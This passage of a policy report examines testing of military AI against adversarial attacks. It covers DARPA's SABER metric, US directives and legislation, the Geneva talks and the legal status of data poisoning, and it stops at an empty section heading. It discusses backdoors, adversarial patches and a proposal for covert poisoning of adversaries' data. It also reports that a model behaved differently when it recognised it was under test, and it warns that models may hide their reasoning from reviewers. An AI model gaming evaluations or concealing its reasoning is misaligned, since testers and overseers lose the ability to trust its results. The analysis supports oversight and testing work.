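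The goal is for R to rise above its baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. Suppose the weights are equal and the baseline attack has P = 0.6, T = 1 and C = 1. Then

R = 1/((0.6 + 1 + 1)/3) = 1.15

If new tools bring the three values down to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, then

R = 1/((0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3) = 1.58

This is an increase of 37 percent, which is above the 20 percent target but short of the 40 percent goal. Other combinations give stranger results:

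| Attack, with equal weights | P | T | C | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | – |
| More damaging, faster and cheaper | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +37% |
| Stops the vehicle completely, but no faster or cheaper | 0 | 1 | 1 | +30% |
| No more damaging, but much faster and cheaper | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +44% |

An attack that stops the vehicle completely would miss the final goal, while one that does no more damage than the baseline would meet it. DARPA has good reason to count time and cost, because an attack that takes months to prepare is little threat to a passing patrol. The agency also says it wants to find a range of useful trade-offs, but anyone using the results would need P, T and C separately, not just R, to tell which trade-off the red team has found.

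The weights can decide whether the team succeeds. If performance counts for 80 percent and time and cost for 10 percent each, the attack in the second row of the table raises R by 45 percent instead of 37 percent, which is enough to meet the goal. DARPA may change the weights between the two exercises to suit the systems' different uses, so R values from the vehicle and the drone may not be comparable.

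R also omits the kind of harm an attack causes. An attack that hides a soldier from the vehicle's sensors could kill someone without slowing the vehicle, so P would stay near 1 and the attack would look almost useless. A drone that returns without finding its target and a drone that hits the wrong truck have both failed, but hitting the wrong truck is far worse. R also has no term for how easily defenders can notice an attack, although DARPA plans to experiment with this.

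Bastian's slides contain two further traps. He describes 1/R as a proxy for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging, so a low value would mean a high risk. For the drone, he lists "mission failure rate" as the measure under attack and "mission success rate" as the measure without one. Taken literally, this turns the ratio round. Suppose the drone normally completes 80 percent of its missions and an attack cuts this to 20 percent:

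intended ratio: P = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

literal ratio: P = 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1

Taken literally, the slide's wording would give an attack that had no effect a P of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, a better score than that of an attack that ruined most missions. The slide is almost certainly loosely worded. The request for proposals, which DARPA issued on the day of the briefing, defines P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, with a value between zero and one.

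### If the attacks fail

SABER sets targets for the attackers but no pass mark for the vehicle or the drone. If R barely rises, the system may be robust or the red team may be weak. The testers could tell which by giving the team a copy of the system with a known weakness. If the team missed that weakness too, its failure against the real system would be little evidence of robustness.

Suppose a capable team attacks a drone 30 times and never succeeds. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, even if the attempts were independent. The result would still be useful to a commander, because it would show that a skilled opponent with a given budget, time and access couldn't easily stop the drone. A commander could infer much less about an opponent with twice the budget or a new method. A single successful attack would be much stronger evidence, because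 it would prove that a weakness exists.

Backdoors are particularly hard to rule out. A trigger made of a 10-by-10 grid of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns, even at a fixed size and position. The National Academies committee called testing all possible triggers intractable. It proposed that testers plant a backdoor themselves, make the model fail, and check whether separate monitoring software detects the failure. This tests the monitor rather than the model, but a good monitor could catch a failure whose cause nobody had predicted. On an attack drone, the monitor may have only seconds to react before impact.

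Each result also applies only to the version that the team attacked. Retraining on pictures of snow or striped trucks changes the weights and may introduce a weakness that the old model didn't have. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore recommends testing throughout a system's life. An army that retrains its detectors overnight, as the Americans did with Maven's in 2022, can't wait nine months for another exercise. It would need a shorter set of attacks to repeat after each update, and the toolkit that SABER's contractors are building might eventually provide one.

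### What the National Academies asked for, and the British approach

The committee found that the US Air Force's process for testing AI was largely "ad hoc". According to the National Academies' *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*, it asked for a senior official with authority over AI testing and for red teams whose findings would inform later tests. The teams were to study an enemy who relies on camouflage and deception, and another who breaks into the network first. SABER's mix of physical and cyber attacks covers both.

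SABER may also settle whether the committee was right to think that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against the protections on fielded Air Force systems. The committee acknowledged that an attack might transfer from a more accessible model. DARPA's red team starts without access, so its record of break-ins would be direct evidence.

The committee also wanted all Air Force AI to follow "zero trust", a security approach in which every user, device and program must keep proving that it has permission. It wrote that this could cover "much, if not all" of the places where an enemy might attack AI. That seems too optimistic, because zero trust would make the database and the model file harder to reach but can't stop an enemy from painting a truck to fool a model. The committee separately recommended research on how much ordinary performance a model loses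 when developers harden it against attacks. The Air Force would need that research to deal with the painted truck, but SABER leaves it to others.

Britain has put more emphasis on responsibility. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires senior officers in each part of the ministry to answer for how their part develops and uses AI. The directive doesn't provide a red team, so those officers still need a way to test whether a system can withstand an attack. SABER is developing such a method but doesn't require anyone to use it. DARPA hopes to pass SABER's results to organisations including US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's operational test office, whose staff Hegseth cut sharply in 2025.

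## United States rules: fast adoption and the duty to test

DARPA can find out whether an attack works, but it can't require the rest of the Pentagon to test for such attacks. That duty has to come from the US rules on military AI, several of which also direct staff to adopt AI faster.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by a person. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. If American forces flew the Hornet, it would be semi-autonomous while its pilot picked the trucks, and autonomous if it picked one itself after losing its link to the pilot.

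The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but according to the Department of War, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the Pentagon can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, and Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

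The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and for new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. An autonomous drone would therefore need testing again after its detector was retrained on striped trucks. But the directive doesn't specify which attacks to try or how many trials are enough.

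On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. It is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no legislation for the command.

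### Software that recommends targets

The directive doesn't cover Maven because Maven doesn't fire weapons. IAPS calls this a critical gap, because decision-support software shapes a decision before any person is involved. An officer can reject every target on a ranked list and still never learn what the software left off. IAPS gives the example of a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Another system might understate the likely harm to civilians because its users seem to want the strike. Researchers have seen both types of failure in experiments with language models, but neither is publicly known to have happened in a targeting cell.

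IAPS wants the directive to require one accountable person for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and a legal review of the software itself. Naming a person would add little work, but with careful review at every stage, the Army would probably have to give up its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

IAPS also wants the software to keep a readable record of the model's reasoning. This could help investigators, but CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) warns against punishing developers for bad reasoning found in these records. Models trained to suppress such reasoning may learn to hide it rather than stop it.

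There is less agreement about how to close the gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update. A House subcommittee instead proposed guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover Maven without calling it a weapon. They might also cover a chatbot that summarises a report for a planner, so the Pentagon would need to decide how much influence counts as material.

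### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring that come from the Pentagon's own rules rather than from law. Directive 3000.09 is one of those rules, so in principle the board might be able to waive its testing requirements, although no report suggests that it has.

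Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to prove that the approach works, with monthly progress reports to senior leaders. The first demonstrations were due in July, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed that date and had not commented on the projects' status.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), known as Memorandum 11, directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, so a detector trained in the desert would have to work in snow to count as robust.

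Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. They are mostly right, though the memorandum gives some preparatory work to named officials. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. Officials also had to plan an AI test range, if Congress paid for it, and work with companies to counter distillation. The larger weakness is that the memorandum doesn't require a test result before deployment, so an agency could field a model on day 30 and finish testing it later.

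### What Congress has ordered

LawAI, a legal research institute, counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Sections 1512 and 1513 bear most directly on attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI, including protection against AI-specific threats. Section 1513 calls for a risk-based framework of physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI that the Pentagon buys, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*.

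The act also authorised a sandbox (an isolated place to try out models) and a cross-functional team to write a standard method for assessing them. A steering committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs was to study the most advanced AI. DefenseScoop reported when negotiators released the bill that the committee's deadline was 1 April 2026.

Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had not set up the sandbox, the evaluation team, or a governance subcommittee meant to decide who is responsible for AI oversight, though all three deadlines had passed. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the security policy, which was due in mid-June.

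Congress is now working on the act for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would write the directive's review process into law, putting it beyond the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would create a repository of failures and near misses and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft omits that ban. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

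The House Armed Services Committee's drafters likewise listed both a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differed. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes regional test hubs and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The June provisions on human judgment were committee proposals. Neither December text binds the Pentagon until Congress passes a single bill and the president signs it.

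### Who would run the tests

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, is the obvious candidate to do this work. The Senate committee's draft would make it responsible for testing autonomous systems against adaptive adversaries. But in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half and gave it seven days to carry out the change. Kane and Chaudhry report that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

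The Responsible AI office, which had filled three of its ten posts by February, began work on clearer testing procedures in the spring. It then lost staff to a resignation programme and a return-to-office order. That leaves the Pentagon relying heavily on vendor-supplied benchmarks. The results may be accurate, but vendors choose what to measure and have products to sell. The 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts was more useful because soldiers tested the system on the kind of work they do.

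Some of the missing capacity would be fairly cheap to rebuild. Suppose eight vendors each release a major model every three months, and one team needs four weeks to test a model for one use:

8 × 4 releases × 4 weeks = 128 team-weeks a year

Three teams could do that. If the Pentagon wanted separate tests for ten uses, such as targeting and supply planning, it would need about 27 teams. Those teams would take more people than the present offices can spare, but few for an organisation of three million people.

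Testing is still possible within the 30-day limit. If a model completes 3,000 representative tasks without a serious error, testers can have 95 percent confidence that its true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. At five minutes per answer, marking them would take 250 hours, or about a week for six people. Writing 3,000 tasks that resemble the real work would be harder, and many would need classified data. The measured error rate would also be a poor guide to how the model performs against an opponent who searches for tasks it fails.

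Passing a test may also be weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. CNAS reports that on some tests of misbehaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated in more than 80 percent of cases that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. Testers therefore need to make their tasks look like ordinary work and keep monitoring models after release.

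The Pentagon has good reason to complain about slow procedures. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and the vendor may have replaced the model several times by then. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up certification with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring. They would keep a separate test of whether the model does its job, which would include attacks such as prompt injection and be repeated for every new version.

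### Whether delay or error costs more

The Pentagon's strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system pursues the goals its users intend. Soldiers waiting for a better tool may die because they don't have it, and an opponent may field one first.

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, argues in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the Pentagon must move faster. He blames the delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, not on policies or ethical worries. If he is right, waiving test rules would save little time.

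Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that the strategy measures success by how fast the Pentagon adopts AI rather than how well the AI works. They recall the "one-target, one-bomb" claim for laser-guided weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Congress's auditors later found that aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. This example is a good argument for independent measurement, but it doesn't show that AI will disappoint in the same way.

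The Patriot air defence system's record provides evidence for both fast adoption and thorough testing. In 1991 a timing error in its software let an Iraqi missile through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. Corrected software reached the base the next day. Faster delivery would have helped, and so would a test that ran the system for as long as its crews did. Errors can also deprive an army of the use of a weapon. Scharre writes that the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the 2003 invasion after it shot down a second friendly aircraft.

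A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to know. Let p be the chance that a new model has a serious flaw that testing would catch, H the harm the flaw would otherwise do, b the benefit of using the model for a month, and m the length of the test in months. Waiting is worthwhile when

p × H > b × m

Suppose a model would save five lives a month, testing it would take two months, and an undetected flaw would kill 100 people. Ten people would die because of the delay, so the test would save lives overall only if it had more than a 10 percent chance of catching such a flaw. In software that fills in travel forms, a flaw would do so little harm that a long test would rarely be worth the delay. A single 30-day rule for both uses is therefore hard to justify.

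Nobody has published these numbers for military AI. The Pentagon could estimate p by recording how often its tests find serious flaws, and H from an incident repository like the one the Senate committee proposed. It could estimate b by giving a new model to some units a few months before others and comparing their work.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model without those limits and held that the government should decide which lawful uses are appropriate. The dispute became public in February, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. American law uses that term for the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system through one of its suppliers, not for a disagreement over a supplier's terms of use.

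Claude was already part of Maven, and Central Command used it in the Iran campaign that began on 28 February. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose leading models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Memorandum 11, issued in June, orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year. Kane and Chaudhry read this clause as a response to Anthropic. At the end of August the dispute was still keeping Claude off GenAI.mil.

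The Pentagon has a strong argument that it should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander can't base plans on software whose maker may forbid a mission. Kane and Chaudhry also see problems in leaving such decisions to private companies, but they argue that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim that it alone should decide.

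Whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon is partly a technical matter, so independent tests could narrow that disagreement, but they cannot settle how much surveillance a government should conduct. Memorandum 11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which leaves the limit to whatever the law and officials allow. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties "lip service".

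### One supplier or eight

A military that depends on one supplier can lose its model through a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a successful attack. Eight suppliers reduce that danger but give an opponent more companies to break into. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one breach is then

1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.15

or 15 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single supplier. If all eight models can read the same secret files, one breach may be enough to expose them. If each model sees only the files for its own job, a breach is more likely but does less damage.

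Having eight suppliers therefore protects the Pentagon better against losing service than against leaking secrets. But a spare model is useful only if staff have already tested it on the same task and connected it to the same data. The models may also share weaknesses, since an attack built on one can work against another.

To reduce this dependence, Memorandum 11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a model that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on changes also helps testers, because a test result applies only to the version they examined. But a contract can't physically stop a company from switching off a model on its own servers. To prevent that, the Pentagon would need to run a copy on computers it controls, and it would then have to guard the weights itself.

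## International rules on using military AI and on attacking it

The law of armed conflict applies to both sides in a war, and the Pentagon can't rewrite it the way it can rewrite its own directives. States set out much of that law in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine, Britain and China have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it accepts the basic rules on choosing targets as customary law, which binds every state. These rules don't mention AI, but they place duties on both the people who use a detector and the people who try to fool it.

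### Choosing targets with a detector that an enemy can fool

Distinction means that armed forces may aim attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack include doing "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be.

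If an enemy can only hide tanks from a drone's detector, the army using the drone loses targets but breaks no law. A legal problem arises when the army knows that a pattern, or a trigger planted by poisoning, can make the detector label a civilian truck as a tank. The label is then weak evidence, and a commander who knows this must either get another check, such as having a pilot look at the picture, or hold fire.

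Deception can also endanger civilians indirectly. In the earlier example of an army that loosened its detector to catch painted trucks, the detector flagged 90 military vehicles and 45 civilian ones. If a pilot rejects nine in ten of the wrong flags and accepts 95 percent of the right ones, the drones attack

90 × 0.95 = 85.5 military vehicles and 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 civilian ones

so 5 percent of the vehicles they attack are civilian. The law sets no acceptable percentage. Nor does proportionality normally excuse the mistake, because it weighs the harm around a target that really is military. What matters is whether the commander did what was feasible to tell the two kinds of vehicle apart.

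### Whether the commander must test

No treaty requires a commander to test for adversarial attacks. Any such duty has to come from the word "feasible", which states usually take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A platoon leader with one drone and a headquarters with months to plan a campaign both have to act on what they already know. The platoon leader can't assemble a red team, but the headquarters can ask for one, or at least for the results of earlier tests.

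The state has a stronger duty under Article 36 of the protocol, which requires parties to determine whether a new weapon's use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Enemy deception is an ordinary circumstance of war, so a review that tests the weapon only against undisguised vehicles seems incomplete.

The law probably requires a state to look for weaknesses in a weapon before fielding it, and a commander to compensate for any that are known. A government lawyer could object that Article 36 prescribes no test method, and that being open to deception does not make equipment illegal, since an enemy can fool human observers too. That objection is fair for occasional mistakes but less convincing for a learned model, because every drone that runs the same model may make the same mistake on the same day. Few states publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely check whether a state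 looked for weaknesses.

Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare" that needs a review under Article 36. States outside the protocol don't have this duty, although the United States, which is one of them, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on new rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

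The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or adversarial attacks, though several clauses are relevant to them. One would forbid the use of these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", and effects are hard to anticipate when an enemy can choose the detector's inputs. Another calls for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use but doesn't mention an opponent. States should also prevent "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", but data poisoning introduces bias deliberately. Finally, states should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, but no equivalent clause covers changes made by an intruder.

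The convention's parties were more explicit in 2019, when they endorsed nonbinding guiding principles under which states that acquire such weapons should consider "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". Directive 3000.09, which includes tests against adversaries who adapt, requires more of American forces than the December draft would require of any state.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation that found they removed a requirement for the weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. Those words were the closest thing to a rule on robustness. Neither is in the December draft, so delegates had apparently added them during 2026. The diplomats also removed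 a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI, along with references to traceability, which could have helped investigators tell an attack from an ordinary model error.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the final text sufficient for negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states had already accepted the expert group's drafts as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's research team.

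The group's Dutch chair put on record that the agreed definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", rather than on its intended purpose, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. A Hornet that can select a truck by itself after losing its link would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon, even if its operators always plan to choose the target themselves. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Sending a drone after "that convoy" might fall outside the definition, while sending it after "military trucks on this road" would not.

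### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that they wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years.

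*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to these proposals. By Thursday evening, delegates had placed all the operative parts of the text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russia objected, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but the outcome he reports matches other accounts.

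The group of experts now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

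The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a September preparatory meeting. In it, Russia says existing law is enough and each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Turkey opposes a binding instrument and says nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Without that access, outsiders would find it hard to check for poisoning. China asks for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain praises the convention as uniquely suited to the subject. Austria complains of last-minute deletions and warns that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would settle nothing.

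The figure in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is the campaign's own count. JURIST describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) that way, but neither the United States nor Russia joined them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members, but it wouldn't bind the two governments that did most to weaken the Geneva text.

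Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons would leave out Maven, because a person approves each of its strikes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about rules should name particular kinds of system, since decision support raises different problems from a weapon that finds its own target. This helps explain why one text can't cover everything. But both kinds of system can be deceived, and the same poisoned detector could steer a drone and draw boxes on a headquarters map.

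### Votes, summits and a declaration

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they aren't binding. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of support for controls on AI weapons. On military AI more broadly, the United States voted for a resolution in 2024 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one in 2025. The American delegation objected that the text risked leading to global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution authorised three days of talks in 2026.

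A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers logistics and decision support as well as weapons. The third summit, due in September 2025, took place in February 2026, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that only 35 of the 85 states present signed the summit's declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The declaration calls for shared principles on responsible use, which is much less specific than a duty to test against deception.

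The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It calls for rigorous testing of the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI throughout its life. "Security" can reasonably include resistance to poisoning and adversarial patches, but the declaration doesn't name either and isn't legally binding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggests that middle powers should carry REAIM forward whether or not Washington and Beijing take part, and that its summits could take over some of the training done under the American declaration. That would help states with few experts of their own, but it would do little to restrain the countries with the most military AI.

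### Ruses, perfidy and what a machine can believe

The law on deceiving an enemy is more settled. Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war and lists camouflage and decoys as examples. Painting stripes on a military truck to mislead a detector is therefore lawful, and so is using a computed pattern that makes the detector classify the truck as bare road. Both methods hide the truck without claiming any protection that the law gives to civilians.

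Perfidy is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by deceiving them into believing that the law protects someone. A soldier who pretends to be a civilian to get close and shoot commits perfidy. The protocol separately forbids misusing the red cross emblem, even if nobody gets hurt.

A pattern that makes a military object look civilian only to a machine is harder to classify. For example, an adversarial pattern might make the enemy's detector label an army truck a school bus, though people can see what it is. If the truck only delivers fuel, its crew hasn't killed, injured or captured anyone through the trick, so the definition of perfidy isn't met. If the crew instead uses the pattern to drive past an automatic gun at a checkpoint and shoots the guards, the deception has helped them to kill. Whether this is perfidy then depends on whether fooling the machine counts as inviting the confidence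 of an adversary.

The protocol refers to acts that "lead him to believe" in a protected status. Read literally, this wording makes the crew's act a ruse, because a detector has no beliefs and no person saw a bus. The opposing argument is that the adversary is the whole armed force, which programmed the gun not to fire on buses out of respect for civilians. On this view, the crew exploited that respect, much as a soldier in civilian clothes would.

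The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better. If enemies regularly fake the label "bus", an army has a reason to set its guns to ignore the label, which endangers people in real buses. But criminal courts are reluctant to read an offence more broadly than its wording, and no court appears to have decided such a case. States could settle the question by agreeing that the ban covers confidence that a force has built into its machines.

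### Poisoning data that hospitals also use

Many developers start from the same public image collections, whether they are building a tank detector or a model that reads medical scans. If a state poisons one of these collections during a war to weaken an enemy's detectors, it could also corrupt models that hospitals train on the same images.

The rule of distinction protects civilian objects, but lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought that data, being intangible, is not an object. A minority would protect essential civilian data such as tax records. France holds that distinction covers civilian data, including medical and bank data, while a senior Israeli government lawyer has argued that only tangible things are objects.

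The dispute matters less for the hospitals than it seems to. Most of the same experts would treat a cyber operation as an attack if its authors could reasonably expect it to injure people, whatever the status of the data. If a hospital's model checks 100,000 scans a year, 1 percent of them show a tumour, and poisoning lowers the share it finds from 90 to 88 percent, then it misses

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 20

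more tumours a year. Fifty such hospitals would miss 1,000 more. Doctors might catch some of them, but a state planning the operation would have to weigh this harm against the military advantage, and it couldn't know who had downloaded the collection.

Calling data an object wouldn't automatically protect the collection either. If an army trains its detectors on the data, the collection could become a military objective, as a bridge can when an army's convoys use it. The proportionality rule would still limit how much an attack on the collection could harm hospitals. Whether data counts as an object matters most when nobody is physically hurt, for example if an army erases a civilian archive.

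Who is harmed also depends on the method of poisoning. Wrong labels like those in TNO's experiment make a detector worse even on clean pictures, so the damage would reach everyone who used the data. A backdoor triggered only by a mark on one army's tanks would be much more selective, since the mark would never appear in a hospital scan. But TNO's results suggest that such a backdoor is difficult to plant through pictures alone.

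### The case for covert poisoning

In a June 2025 Lieber Institute essay, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes poisoning adversaries' training data as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. The president would have to approve the operation formally and notify Congress, and the United States would not acknowledge its role. The poisoning could begin in peacetime, so that the enemy's models would already be unreliable when a war started.

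Conti acknowledges that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but he would apply its principles as policy. Planners would poison models that recognise military vehicles and would avoid systems that support civilian infrastructure. They would design triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations. He claims only that poisoning may "statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". Even a small increase could make an enemy distrust its software and return to slower human analysis.

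The proposal is most defensible when the attacker is a compromised engineer inside an adversary's programme. Conti thinks this method would have the best chance of success, but he also rates it as the hardest and riskiest. An engineer with access to a military laboratory could poison data that no hospital uses. Tampering with a public dataset would be easier, but it would lose most of the selectivity his legal argument depends on. The poison could also outlast the war, because nobody can recall every copy of a dataset or every model trained on it.

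A successful operation could still kill civilians. Conti expects some adversaries to keep using a degraded system if it is still destructive. A detector that has learned to overlook American tanks might also mistake other vehicles for targets. He warns that the adversary could then blame the United States, and he treats this mainly as a problem of reputation. The risk of such errors is also a reason to doubt that planners could keep the effects within the limits he sets. Presidential approval makes the operation lawful under American law, but it could still violate another state's sovereignty.

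The other objection is that a poisoning operation, if discovered, would show others a working method and make it harder for the United States to object when they used it. Conti describes the United States as particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He expects adversaries to develop poisoning anyway, in which case American restraint would gain little. But the country that depends most on learned models also has the most to lose if poisoning becomes normal. Conti's recommendation depends on the gains outweighing that loss, and he doesn't estimate whether they would.

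### How a deceived model could start or widen a war

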